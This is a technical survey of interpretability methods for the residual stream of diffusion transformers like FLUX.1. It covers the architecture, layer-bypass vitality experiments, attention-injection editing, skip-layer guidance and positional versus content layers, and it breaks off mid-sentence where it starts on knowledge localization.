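# Residual-stream interpretability methods in diffusion transformers such as Flux

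## How Flux is built and what its residual stream is

FLUX.1 is a family of text-to-image models that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. Like other diffusion models, they start from random noise and remove it over several steps to produce an image. Earlier generators mostly did this with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image representation and then enlarges it. FLUX.1 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 instead use a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer used this way is called a diffusion transformer.

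A transformer keeps one vector for each token. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word, and in FLUX.1 it can also be a small square of the image. The network is a long sequence of blocks, each of which computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total is the residual stream. Much interpretability research on language models relies on the fact that blocks only add to this total, which lets a researcher leave out one block's update, decode the total partway through the network, divide it into parts, or add a vector from outside.

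None of these operations requires the tokens to be words. If they also work on image generators, that would suggest they depend on the additive architecture rather than on something specific to language. They also have a practical advantage, since retraining a 12-billion-parameter model to stop drawing something unwanted is very expensive, whereas adding a vector to its hidden states leaves the weights unchanged, as Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) point out in *SHIFT*.

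When Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, it published weights and code but no technical account of the architecture. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the architecture from the source code, and papers from other groups match this reconstruction on the main points.

### Noise and velocity

FLUX.1 works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, rather than on pixels. The latent is an eighth as high and an eighth as wide as the image, with 16 numbers at each position. A separate pair of networks, the autoencoder, converts images to latents and back.

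Let $x_0$ be the latent of a finished image and $\varepsilon$ an array of Gaussian noise of the same size. The noisy latent at time $t$ is a mixture of the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

At $t=1$ it is pure noise and at $t=0$ it is the clean latent. Differentiating with respect to $t$ gives the velocity,

$$v = \frac{dx_t}{dt} = \varepsilon - x_0,$$

which is the same at every point on the line between this image and this noise. (The name of the training scheme, "rectified flow", refers to these straight paths.) During training, the developers pick an image, a noise sample and a time, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's output $\hat v$ and the true $\varepsilon - x_0$.

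When a user generates an image there is no $x_0$ yet. The sampler draws pure noise, runs the transformer to get $\hat v$, and moves the latent a short distance towards the image:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\,\hat v$$

The sampler repeats this step until $t=0$. Because $x_t = x_0 + t\,v$, each predicted velocity $\hat v$ gives an estimate of the finished latent, $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,\hat v$, which a researcher can decode into an image at any step. Early estimates tend to be blurry because a network that minimises squared error outputs an average over the possible answers, and near $t=1$ almost any image that fits the prompt is still possible.

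*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) labels the image $x_0$ and the noise $x_1$, as above. Greenberg swaps the labels, which flips the sign of the velocity.

### One denoising step, from input to output

For a 512 × 512 pixel image, the latent has 64 × 64 positions. FLUX.1 groups these into 2 × 2 patches, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 image tokens of 64 numbers each. A linear layer expands each token to 3,072 numbers, the width of the residual stream.

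The prompt enters Flux by two routes. In one, T5, a language model from Google, turns the prompt into up to 512 vectors, one for each text token, and a second linear layer brings these to the same width as the image tokens, 3,072. The image and text tokens together make a starting state of 1,536 vectors, or about 4.7 million numbers.

The other route is through CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. Its text encoder condenses the whole prompt into one vector of 768 numbers, the pooled embedding, which never enters the residual stream. FLUX.1 projects this vector to 3,072 numbers and adds it to an encoding of the time $t$. Some versions also add an encoding of the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the image should follow the prompt. The sum is the modulation vector, $e$.

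Flux then applies 19 double-stream blocks (numbered 0 to 18) and 38 single-stream blocks (19 to 56), for a total of 57. Hugging Face's *FluxTransformer2DModel* documentation, the image-editing paper *ReFlex* (2025) and *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) all give these counts. Helbling and colleagues report 18 double-stream blocks, which looks like a mistake.

**Double-stream blocks.** Text tokens and image tokens have separate weights here and separate residual streams. A block begins by normalising each token's vector and then rescaling and shifting it by amounts that it computes from $e$:

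$$\mathrm{mod}(X; e) = (1 + s(e)) \odot \mathrm{LN}(X) + b(e)$$

LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Next comes attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. Every token produces a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key decides how much of the second token's value the first one receives. FLUX.1 does this in 24 parallel heads of 128 dimensions each. Although the text and image tokens compute their queries, keys and values with different weights, the block then joins them into a single sequence:

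$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{txt}};Q_{\text{img}}]\,[K_{\text{txt}};K_{\text{img}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{128}}\right)[V_{\text{txt}};V_{\text{img}}]$$

In joint attention, image tokens attend to text tokens and to each other. Text tokens also attend to image tokens, so the representation of the prompt changes as it passes through the network. Unlike in most language models, tokens in FLUX.1 can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) notes that one cannot point to a single layer where text and image combine in the successor model FLUX.2, which has the same two kinds of block.

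FLUX.1 encodes position only in attention, where it rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's row and column. It adds no positional embeddings to the residual stream. All text tokens get the same position, zero, so word order has to reach the transformer through the T5 embeddings.

The block splits the attention output back into text and image, multiplies each part by a gate $g_1(e)$ and adds it to the stream. A feed-forward network (MLP), which treats each token on its own, does the same with a second gate. For either stream:

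$$X' = X + g_1(e)\odot \mathrm{Attn}$$
$$X'' = X' + g_2(e)\odot \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{mod}_2(X'; e)\big)$$

The gate scales only the update, which the block then adds to the unchanged old state. AMD's *Flux architecture deep dive* shows this plain addition in its pseudo-code, and Mazur and colleagues show it in their equations. Greenberg describes the gated step as "alpha-blended", which, taken literally, would mean that the block fades the old state out as it brings the new one in. The residual sum below would then fail.

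**Single-stream blocks.** After block 18 the network puts text and image tokens into one sequence and applies the same weights to all of them. Attention and the feed-forward network now work side by side on the same normalised input $\tilde X = \mathrm{mod}(X; e)$, where in the double-stream blocks the second had to wait for the first. A copy of the model code on Hugging Face shows how the results come together. The block sets the attention output $A(\tilde X)$ and the feed-forward activations $H(\tilde X)$ next to each other and multiplies both by a single matrix:

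$$X_{l+1} = X_l + g(e)\odot W\,[A(\tilde X_l);\,H(\tilde X_l)]$$

Attention and the feed-forward network share the matrix, but the product separates into $W_A A + W_H H$, so one can still tell what each added.

**Final layer and decoder.** After block 56, the network discards the text tokens. A final layer normalises and modulates the image tokens once more and projects each from 3,072 numbers back to 64, the size of a latent patch. The result is the velocity, which the sampler uses to update the latent at each step. The autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels only after the last step.

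### The residual sum

All of a block's internal work ends in an addition, so one can write every block in the same short form, as Konovalova and colleagues do for the double-stream blocks:

$$X_{l+1} = X_l + R_l(X_l; e)$$

$X_l$ is the state of all tokens entering block $l$, and $R_l$ is the total update, gates included. Applying this twice gives $X_2 = X_0 + R_0 + R_1$, and carrying on through all 57 blocks gives

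$$X_{57} = X_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{56} R_l(X_l; e)$$

The final state is the input plus everything the blocks added. Each block's addition splits into an attention part and a feed-forward part, and the attention part splits further into one term per head.

This formula is exact, but its terms are not independent. $R_{30}$ is a function of $X_{30}$, which already contains $R_0$ to $R_{29}$. If a researcher deletes $R_5$ and reruns the network, every later update changes too. Block 5's contribution can therefore mean either the size and direction of $R_5$ itself or the change in the output when $R_5$ is removed and the later blocks are recomputed, and these two measures can differ widely.

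The step from the final state to the velocity is also not quite additive, because layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum. Mazur and colleagues handle the same problem inside the network by fixing the divisor at its value for the given input. Doing the same at the final layer gives each $R_l$ an exact share of the velocity for that input.

Text tokens pass through the blocks alongside the image tokens, but the final layer discards them. An update to a text token can therefore affect the picture only if it reaches the image tokens through attention in a later block, so what the last block, block 56, adds to the text tokens has no effect.

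### Three differences from a language model

FLUX.1 runs many times over the same image and revises all of it each time, whereas a language model runs once for each new token and then leaves that token unchanged. Konovalova and colleagues use 28 steps for one version of the model and 4 for another, which makes 1,596 and 228 block computations per image. Only the latent carries over from one step to the next. Each step builds a new residual stream from the updated latent and the same T5 embeddings, so a change to the hidden states at step 3 can reach step 4 only through the 64 numbers in each latent patch. Every block runs at every step, so an experimenter has to choose at which steps to intervene.

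The second difference is in the output. The last layer of a language model produces a score for every entry in a vocabulary, so a state from the middle of the network decodes into a ranked list of words, and the effect of an intervention is a change in some word's probability. FLUX.1 outputs continuous numbers. Before researchers can say that a block changed "the dog", they have to judge the decoded picture by eye or with a similarity measure or classifier, and every result depends partly on which they choose.

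Modulation is the third, and it probably causes the most trouble for methods from language models. In a typical language model, the scaling inside each layer uses weights that stay fixed after training. In FLUX.1, the scales, shifts and gates all depend on $e$, and therefore on the time and the prompt. Where a gate is near zero, the block adds almost nothing in that channel on that step, whatever it computes. The same vector in the residual stream may strongly affect later blocks at one step and weakly affect them at another. The residual sum still holds because, as Mazur and colleagues observe, the gates are constants within a single step on a single prompt.

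Modulation also carries information from the prompt to every block without going through the residual stream. If a researcher removes every trace of "cat" from the text tokens, the pooled CLIP embedding still encodes "cat" and shapes every block's update. Konovalova and colleagues therefore alter both the text tokens and the pooled embedding.

### The versions of the model

FLUX.1 has three main variants, pro, dev and schnell, which share the same architecture. Black Forest Labs has released the weights of dev for non-commercial use and those of schnell for any use, but has not released the weights of pro.

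The two open variants, dev and schnell, were made by distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another. Image generators commonly run twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Dev was distilled to produce the exaggerated result in one run, with the guidance scale as an input. Schnell was distilled to reduce the number of steps to about four. Greenberg describes schnell as distilled from pro, while *NanoFLUX* (2026), a paper on compressing the model, describes it as distilled from dev. For an experimenter, the step count matters more than which model schnell was distilled from. An experiment on thousands of images takes far less compute with schnell than with dev, but each schnell step covers a much larger part of the way from noise to image, so a finding about the "first step" in one model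 may not hold in the other.

According to Greenberg, the double-stream blocks of FLUX.1 follow the design of Stable Diffusion 3, which came out earlier in 2024. Mazur and colleagues report that all 24 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are double-stream, and that 13 of them have an extra attention operation for image tokens alone. Text and image therefore never share weights in this model.

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 in November 2025. The announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025), describes a rectified-flow transformer that has a new latent space and uses the 24-billion-parameter vision-language model Mistral-3 instead of T5 and CLIP. The open dev version has 32 billion parameters. The announcement doesn't give block counts, but a configuration file for a compressed copy of the model on Hugging Face does. *EagleDepth* (2026) and *ImageTTS* (2026), which reuse the small klein version for other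 tasks, give matching descriptions of it.

| | FLUX.1 | FLUX.2 dev | FLUX.2 klein 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 billion | 32 billion | 3.9 billion |
| Double-stream blocks | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| Single-stream blocks | 38 | 48 | 20 |
| Width of the residual stream | 3,072 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Numbers per latent patch | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Text encoder | T5 and CLIP | Mistral-3 | Qwen3 |

The residual sum holds for FLUX.2 as it does for FLUX.1, with different numbers of terms, but two changes could disrupt a method tuned on FLUX.1. First, double-stream blocks make up a third of FLUX.1 but only a seventh of FLUX.2 dev, so methods that need a separate text stream apply to a smaller share of the blocks. Second, modulation is simpler. Xu, Gu and colleagues report in *Welcome FLUX.2* that the blocks now share their modulation parameters, whereas each block of FLUX.1 has its own. The FLUX.2 configuration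 file also has no entry for a pooled prompt embedding, so modulation appears to depend on the step but not on the prompt, which would mean that the prompt no longer has a route around the residual stream.

Black Forest Labs announced *FLUX 3* (2026), a single model for images, video and audio, in July 2026. In October it released the weights of *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), a 5.6-billion-parameter image model. Most interpretability research on Flux still concerns FLUX.1.

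### What each method needs from the residual stream

The architecture guarantees that the residual stream is a sum, but every language-model method that researchers have tried on these networks also relies on properties that it does not guarantee. Skipping a block, or bypass, is informative only if the later blocks can still work with a state that lacks one update. A lens, which decodes an intermediate state as though it were the final one, requires the blocks to write in roughly the format that the final layer takes as input, well before the end of the network. Attributing part of an image to a single attention head requires separating that head's term from the others and tracing it to something visible in the output. Steering assumes that adding a vector in a fixed direction changes one property of the image and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a state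 as a combination of learned features, require each state to be close to a sum of a few features from a large set.

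## Skipping layers to find which ones the image depends on

The simplest experiment the residual stream allows is to skip one block's update and look at the resulting image. The skipped block passes its input on unchanged ($X_{l+1} = X_l$), and every later block runs as usual on the altered state. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues did this to each of the 57 blocks of FLUX.1-dev in *Stable Flow* (2024).

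The layer-skipping experiments were meant to support image editing. The editing method copies features from the original image's generation into the generation of a second image, which requires choosing the layers to copy into. Editors built on U-Nets could choose layers by resolution, since different layers of a U-Net handle coarse and fine structure. FLUX.1 works at one resolution throughout, so a layer's position gives little indication of its role.

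### The bypass experiment

Avrahami and colleagues had ChatGPT write 64 varied prompts, each about one main object in some setting, and paired each prompt with a fixed random seed. The seed sets the starting noise, so two runs with the same prompt and seed give the same image unless the network changes. The team first generated 64 reference images with the full model, using 15 sampling steps and a guidance scale of 3.5. They then removed one block at a time, from block 0 to block 56, and regenerated all 64 images each time. This produced 3,648 altered images, each with a reference image from the same prompt and seed.

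To compare them the team used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that turns an image into a vector, with similar vectors for images of similar content. Let $M(s_i,p_i)$ be the image that the full model makes from seed $s_i$ and prompt $p_i$, let $M_{-l}(s_i,p_i)$ be the image with layer $l$ bypassed, and let $d$ be the DINOv2 similarity of two images, which is 1 if they are identical. The vitality of a layer is 1 minus the mean similarity over the $k=64$ pairs:

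$$\mathrm{vitality}(l) = 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big(M(s_i,p_i),\,M_{-l}(s_i,p_i)\big)$$

A layer scores 0 if bypassing it changes nothing and close to 1 if the altered images have almost nothing in common with the references. Layers that score at or above a threshold count as vital. Avrahami and colleagues don't state the threshold, but their lists for FLUX.1 contain exactly ten layers whichever similarity measure they use, so in practice "vital" seems to mean the ten highest-scoring layers.

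### Which layers are vital

In FLUX.1-dev, the vital layers are 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. Bypassing layer 0 leaves only noise. Bypassing layer 18 changes the overall structure of the picture and the identity of its subject, while bypassing layer 56 changes texture and fine detail. Bypassing a non-vital layer, such as 5 or 52, changes the image only slightly.

The team repeated the scoring with DINOv1 (the predecessor of DINOv2), CLIP's image encoder, and LPIPS, which compares images through the internal features of an image-recognition network.

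| Similarity measure | Ten layers whose bypass changes the image most, largest effect first |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1, 0, 2, 18, 53, 28, 54, 17, 56, 25 |
| DINOv1 | 1, 0, 2, 18, 53, 56, 54, 25, 28, 17 |
| CLIP | 2, 0, 1, 18, 53, 56, 54, 4, 17, 3 |
| LPIPS | 0, 1, 2, 18, 17, 56, 53, 54, 6, 4 |

Eight layers appear in all four lists, and only the inclusion of layers 25 and 28 depends on the measure. But all four measures use the same images, so their agreement isn't evidence that the same layers matter for other prompts or sampling settings.

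The word "vital" also covers effects of very different sizes. Removing layer 0, 1 or 2 reduces similarity almost to zero. The published plot for the other 54 layers has an axis that starts at about 0.8, so even removing layer 18 leaves the image much closer to its reference than removing layer 0, which produces noise.

The exact ranking among those 54 layers is uncertain. Avrahami and colleagues report the spread of each layer's similarity scores, such as 0.116 for layer 17, which is on the DINOv2 list, and 0.135 for layer 6, which is not. These figures are probably standard deviations, although they call them variances, because scores that average above 0.8 could hardly have variances that large. If so, layer 17's mean has a standard error of about $0.116/\sqrt{64} \approx 0.015$, and most layers' means lie within 0.2 of each other. A different set of 64 prompts could easily change the last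 few places.

The ten vital layers are spread across the transformer, as Avrahami and colleagues stress, but the eight on which all the measures agree are in three places: at the input (0, 1 and 2), at the last two double-stream blocks (17 and 18), and near the output (53, 54 and 56). Each place borders a different part of the network, so these layers may convert the state from one format to another. Skipping them would then damage the image even if they contribute little to what it shows.

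Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *TexTailor*, and their results fit this pattern. They removed one block at a time from FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image, using 633 prompts with five seeds each. They report that the models are sensitive to losing the earliest blocks (roughly 0 to 5) and late ones, but much less sensitive to losing middle blocks. Qwen-Image is the most robust of the three. In FLUX.1-dev, block 18 again stands out, which they suggest is possibly due to the boundary between the two kinds of block.

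The boundary explanation fits Stable Diffusion 3 less well. Avrahami and colleagues find that layers 0, 7, 8 and 9 are vital in this model. Bypassing layer 0 gives noise, as in FLUX.1, and bypassing 7, 8 or 9 gives severe distortions. Bypassing layer 1 does the most damage in FLUX.1 by the DINOv2 score, but makes only a modest difference in Stable Diffusion 3. If this model has only double-stream blocks, as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium does, then a change of block type cannot explain why layers 7 to 9 are vital.

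It is also possible to skip only part of a block. *Stable Flow* skips attention and the feed-forward network together. *QK-Edit* (2026) describes skipping them separately in HunyuanVideo, a video generator with the same kind of joint attention. Skipping attention changed the spatial arrangement of the scene, while skipping the feed-forward network had a negligible effect. The evidence consists of example frames without scores, so it only hints that much of the layout change from skipping a whole block comes from the loss of attention.

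### Copying a source image into the vital layers

Avrahami and colleagues then used the vital layers for editing, which doubles as a test of whether the ranking means anything. Two generations run side by side from the same seed, one with a source prompt ("A photo of a person") and one with an edited prompt ("A photo of a person holding an avocado"). At the chosen layers, the second generation keeps its own queries but takes the keys and values of its image tokens from the first:

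$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{txt}};Q_{\text{img}}]\,[K_{\text{txt}};K^{\text{source}}_{\text{img}}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{128}}\right)[V_{\text{txt}};V^{\text{source}}_{\text{img}}]$$

Each image token of the edited picture can draw on the source picture or the new prompt. Its attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one means less on the other. A photograph has no prompt or seed of its own, so to edit one, the team first runs the sampler backwards to find noise that would produce it.

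The automatic evaluation used edits of photographs from the COCO dataset and three scores computed with CLIP. The first compares the edited image with the new prompt, the second compares it with the source image, and the third measures whether the image changed in the same direction as the text.

| Layers that receive the source's keys and values | Match to new prompt | Similarity to source | Match of image change to text change |
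|---|---|---|---|
| Vital layers | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| All layers | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| As many non-vital layers | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

Injection at all layers makes the model copy the source regardless of the new prompt, while injection at non-vital layers lets it follow the prompt but loses much of the source. Of the three options, injection at the vital layers best balances preserving the source with following the prompt, and its third score is clearly the highest.

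Avrahami and colleagues explain this by the balance of attention between text and image. They illustrate it with only two points in one picture, the man with the avocado. In vital layers, a point in the region to be edited attends strongly to the word "avocado", while a point that should stay the same attends mostly to the image. In non-vital layers, both points attend mostly to the image.

The comparison supports the ranking, but it has only one control group, and the paper doesn't specify which non-vital layers that group contains. The vital set includes the first three blocks, and whatever enters there affects every later block. A control group drawn from blocks 3 to 12, for example, might have preserved the source just as well. Vitality also matches usefulness for editing only loosely, since the team could drop layer 2 from the set even though bypassing it ruins the image. They could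 drop about a fifth of the set with negligible effect, but when they dropped more, faces and backgrounds began to change.

Much of the editor's success also comes from multiplying the photograph's latent by 1.15 before running the sampler backwards, a step unrelated to the choice of layers. This makes the reconstruction far more accurate. Without it, similarity to the source falls to 0.62, lower than with injection at the non-vital layers.

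The user study doesn't show whether the choice of layers matters either, because raters never saw the versions that inject at all layers or at non-vital ones. They compared *Stable Flow* with five other editing methods, giving 320 ratings for each, and preferred it overall in 60% to 74% of comparisons, depending on the method. Of the five, only SDEdit ran on FLUX.1-dev. The other four ran in their original implementations, which are older than FLUX.1, so part of the preference may be for the newer image model.

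Some other editors work without a list of vital layers. *QK-Edit*, also on FLUX.1-dev, replaces the image tokens' queries and keys with those from the source image, but only during the first 30% of the steps. The source then controls where each token attends, while the new generation's own values supply the content. *QK-Edit* scores slightly higher than four other editors on a standard benchmark, though *Stable Flow* is not among them. Injection at all layers may have failed in *Stable Flow* partly because it also copied the values and continued through the last step.

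### Large effects and unfamiliar inputs

If bypassing layer $l$ changes the image a great deal, the layer may have supplied important content, or the later blocks may be failing on unfamiliar input. In training, block $l+1$ only received states that contained $R_l$. Without that update, its input may lie outside the range it learned to process, which could be enough to corrupt its own update and those of all later blocks.

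It helps to split the update into two parts:

$$R_l = \bar R_l(t) + r_l$$

Here $\bar R_l(t)$ is the block's average update at time $t$ over many prompts and noise samples, and $r_l$ is the part specific to the current image. Only $r_l$ can carry information about this dog or avocado, but bypassing the block removes both terms. A block that added the same large pattern to every state would carry no information about the image, but later blocks might fail without that pattern, in which case the block would be measured as highly vital.

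The usual remedy in language-model research is to replace a layer's contribution with its average instead of removing it, so that $X_{l+1} = X_l + \bar R_l(t)$. Later blocks then still receive what the layer typically adds and lose only the part specific to the current input. If layers 17 and 18 remained vital under this test, the case that they carry structure and identity would be much stronger. No published study appears to have tried it on FLUX.1.

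The danger is greatest for early layers, because an error there passes through most of the network. Bypassing block 0 produces noise, which shows that the other 56 blocks cannot work without it but reveals almost nothing about what it computes. Only the final layer comes after block 56, so there are no later blocks to disrupt, and the finding that it affects texture and fine detail is probably the most reliable of the three descriptions. Sampling complicates the results for every layer, because the bypass stays in place for all 15 steps and each step starts from the latent that the previous one altered. A small disturbance at the start can grow into a different composition by the end.

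A gentler test is to scale a block's contribution instead of removing it, with $X_{l+1} = X_l + s\,R_l$, where $s=0$ is a full bypass and $s=1$ is the normal model. Tokhchukov, Mirzoeva and colleagues (2026) did this on FLUX in *Calibri*, using 64 prompts, five seeds and values of $s$ from 0 to 1.5. They measured image quality rather than similarity to the original, using a model trained to predict which images people prefer. Removing certain blocks made the images better, and they report that for every block, some value of $s$ other than 1 beat the unmodified model.

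Picking the best of six values on a small sample will produce some improvements by luck. But when the team searched for a full set of scale factors, one per block, the score on separate test prompts rose from 11.41 to 13.29. In a study with 200 people, raters preferred the calibrated Flux model in 52% of comparisons and the original in 41%. So a changed image isn't necessarily a worse one. DINOv2 similarity is low for a broken picture, but it can also be low for a good picture of a different dog, and vitality doesn't distinguish between the two.

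### Small effects and redundant layers

A small effect is also ambiguous, because two layers may do the same job. Suppose the state of an image token is a multiple of one pattern $u$ that stands for "dog", and that the entries of $u$ have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Layers A and B each add $u$ once, so the state is $2u$. The next block begins with layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation:

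$$\mathrm{LN}(2u) = u, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(u) = u, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(0) = 0$$

Bypassing only A or only B gives the state $u$, and the next block receives exactly what it received before. Bypassing both gives the state 0, and the dog disappears. Each layer has a vitality of 0 and the pair has a vitality of 1, so an experiment that removes one layer at a time would class both as non-vital, although only these two layers produce the dog.

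A real token's state contains much besides $u$, so the cancellation would not be exact. But B computes its update from the state it receives, so it may also write more of the dog if A has not written it, which would have the same effect. Either way, low scores for 47 layers skipped one at a time do not show that the model could do without all 47 at once.

*Stable Flow* includes only single-layer bypasses. Bypassing layers in pairs would reveal the simplest kind of redundancy. FLUX.1 has $57 \times 56 / 2 = 1{,}596$ pairs of layers. At 64 images per pair, testing them all would take 102,144 images, 28 times as many as the single-layer experiment needed. That is a lot of computation but feasible, particularly with the four-step schnell version.

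Li and colleagues came closest to a joint test when they skipped blocks 30, 40 and 50 of FLUX.1-dev together to speed up generation. All three blocks are non-vital by Avrahami's list. Averaged over 400 prompts, a score that predicts human preference fell from 29.05 to 28.86 and an aesthetic score from 6.19 to 6.18. They also left out some of the guidance computations, so this small drop is not due to the blocks alone. The result shows that the model can skip three middle blocks at once with little loss of quality. It is a weak test of redundancy because the blocks are ten apart, and layers that perform the same function might well be neighbours. The scores also measure quality, not whether the image stays the same, and Li and colleagues note that details may change.

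Another test set the text tokens' hidden states to zero at a block instead of removing the block. This did more harm, especially in blocks 0 to 20. A bypass deletes only one term of the residual sum, $R_l$, and leaves everything that earlier blocks have added. Zeroing the text states deletes the running total, including the T5 embeddings, which may explain the greater harm. The image can therefore depend on the information passing through a block even if the block itself can be skipped.

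For the same reason, a non-vital layer can be a good place to intervene. Li and colleagues modified *Stable Flow*'s editing method by multiplying the text tokens' states by 1.5 at blocks 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22, of which only 2 and 17 are vital. Raters preferred the modified method to the original by 59% to 41%, and similarity to the source image hardly changed.

### Guidance that skips layers on purpose

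Some image and video generators now use bypass to improve their output. Where ordinary guidance pushes the result away from a prediction made without the prompt, Hyung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Spatiotemporal Skip Guidance for Enhanced Video Diffusion Sampling*, push it away from a prediction made with a layer skipped. For a model that outputs a velocity, their formula becomes

$$\tilde v = \hat v + w\,(\hat v - \hat v_{-l}),$$

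where $\hat v_{-l}$ is the prediction with layer $l$ skipped and $w$ sets the strength. The sampler follows $\tilde v$. This helps only if the weakened model makes the same kinds of mistake as the full one, only larger, because the difference between the two predictions then points towards better images. A skip that produced noise or an unrelated picture would be useless.

The method worked on three video models when combined with ordinary guidance. On Mochi, a 10-billion-parameter transformer, skipping the 35th of 48 layers raised an image quality score from 0.524 to 0.628 and barely changed the amount of motion. The other two models also improved when a layer near the middle of the network was skipped. Guidance helps only if the weakened prediction is still sensible, so these results are indirect evidence that later layers can still function without one well-chosen layer. Hyung and colleagues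 choose the layer by trial and error for each model, which leads them to avoid layers like FLUX.1's block 0.

The weakened prediction requires an extra run of the network at each step. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (2026) states that this prediction is often a poorer signal than the prediction without the prompt, and recommends skipping layers mainly for large models where training a separate weak model is impractical. *Distill to Loop* (2026) avoids most of the extra computation by taking the weak prediction from an earlier pass through the same repeated blocks.

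Hyung and colleagues also compared two ways of skipping a layer: bypassing it fully, or keeping it but making each token attend only to itself, which disturbs the state less. On Mochi, the full bypass gave better images, scoring 0.628 against 0.555 for the milder skip. On Open-Sora, a smaller model with 28 layers, the full bypass scored 0.550 and the milder skip 0.606, compared with 0.561 for ordinary guidance alone. They attribute the difference to unfamiliar inputs, because a skipped unit in Open-Sora contains two attention layers instead of one and the shallower network has fewer layers in which to recover. They inferred this from the scores and did not examine the hidden states. If they are right, the same bypass can disturb one network mildly and another severely, so vitality scores from different models are not directly comparable.

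## Whether a few layers control the semantics

Avrahami and colleagues found ten layers of FLUX.1-dev that change the image most when bypassed. Bypassing a layer can establish that the image depends on it, but not that the layer controls what the image shows.

To show that a layer carries a particular kind of content, such as a subject's identity, a researcher has to alter that content at the layer and see it change in the image while the rest stays roughly the same. To show that a small set of layers controls the content, the researcher has to produce the change by editing only those layers, and find that editing the same number of other layers has much less effect. Without that comparison, a successful edit at four layers may only mean that any four layers would work.

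### Finding tokens by position or by content

An image token in FLUX.1 can select what it attends to by location or by content. The rotation that encodes position makes the match between query $i$ and key $j$ depend on both:

$$\text{match}_{ij} = q_i^{\top}\,\rho(j-i)\,k_j$$

Here $\rho(j-i)$ is a rotation that depends only on the offset between the two tokens. The offset might dominate in one layer, so that tokens attend to their neighbours regardless of content, while the similarity of $q_i$ and $k_j$ might dominate in another.

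In *FreeFlux*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much each of the 57 layers of FLUX.1-dev relies on position. They generated 250 reference images from 50 prompts with five seeds each. Then, one layer at a time, they left the queries unchanged and either removed the rotation from the image keys or shifted the keys' positions, for example by 20 columns. They compared each new image with its reference pixel by pixel. A large change means that the layer relies on position.

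Layer 2 was the most sensitive. Removing the rotation there badly degraded the image, and shifting the keys produced stripes. Layer 0 was the least sensitive, and the images before and after were almost identical. Sensitivity had no simple relation to depth. Each token in layer 2 may attend to keys at or near its own position, and after a shift of 20 columns the tokens in the leftmost 20 columns have no keys there. Wei and colleagues suggest instead that layer 2 looks up absolute positions, but this is less likely because the rotation encodes only offsets.

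The team formed two groups from the extremes of this measure:

- **Position-dependent:** 1, 2, 4, 26, 30, 54 and 55.
- **Content-dependent:** 0, 7, 8, 9, 10, 18, 25, 28, 37, 42, 45, 50 and 56.

The measurement doesn't fully support the second label. A layer would also look insensitive to position if its image tokens attended mostly to the text, because text tokens all have position zero and the experiment doesn't move them. The same would happen if attention in that layer hardly affected the image, which is plausible for layers 7 to 10, since none of them is vital.

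The edits built on these groups copy keys and values from a source image, as *Stable Flow* does, but which layers they copy into depends on the task. To add an object, Wei and colleagues copy into the position-dependent layers, which keeps the existing scene in place. This often suppresses the new object, so the method first runs a few steps to locate the region that attends to the object's name, then restarts without copying into that region. To change a pose, such as making a standing dog jump, they copy into the content-dependent layers. To replace a background, they copy only the values of the foreground, but into all 57 layers.

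They also tested each group on the other group's task, using 200 prompt pairs per task and CLIP scores like those in *Stable Flow*.

| Layers that receive the source's keys and values | Adding an object: similarity to source | Adding an object: match of image change to text change | Changing a pose: similarity to source | Changing a pose: match of image change to text change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
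| 7 position-dependent | 0.974 | 0.202 | 0.992 | 0.057 |
| 13 content-dependent | 0.926 | 0.198 | 0.940 | 0.153 |
| All 57 | 0.969 | 0.202 | 0.996 | 0.008 |

In both tasks, copying into the seven position-dependent layers keeps the image closer to the source than copying into the thirteen content-dependent ones. So the number of layers can't explain the difference, and the two groups seem to work differently. For pose changes, whether the edit happens depends on which group is used. For added objects, the choice of group mainly affects how well the rest of the scene is preserved, while the object appears mostly because of the free region. Without that region, the match score falls from 0.202 to 0.089.

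In one study, 37 participants chose among five editors, and this editor won 51% of the comparisons for added objects, 74% for pose changes and 81% for backgrounds. *Stable Flow*, which runs on the same model but uses one fixed set of layers, won 12%, 11% and 1%. A single list of important layers is therefore a poor guide to editing in general. However, the experiment sorts layers by how attention finds information and doesn't show what that information is about.

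### How many blocks a character or a style needs

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) addresses content more directly. It tests FLUX and two other image transformers, PixArt-α and SANA, to find the blocks through which six kinds of knowledge enter an image: artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals, and unsafe material such as nudity and violence.

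For a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert", they measure how much the tokens for "the Batman" add to the image tokens in each block. The contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$ is

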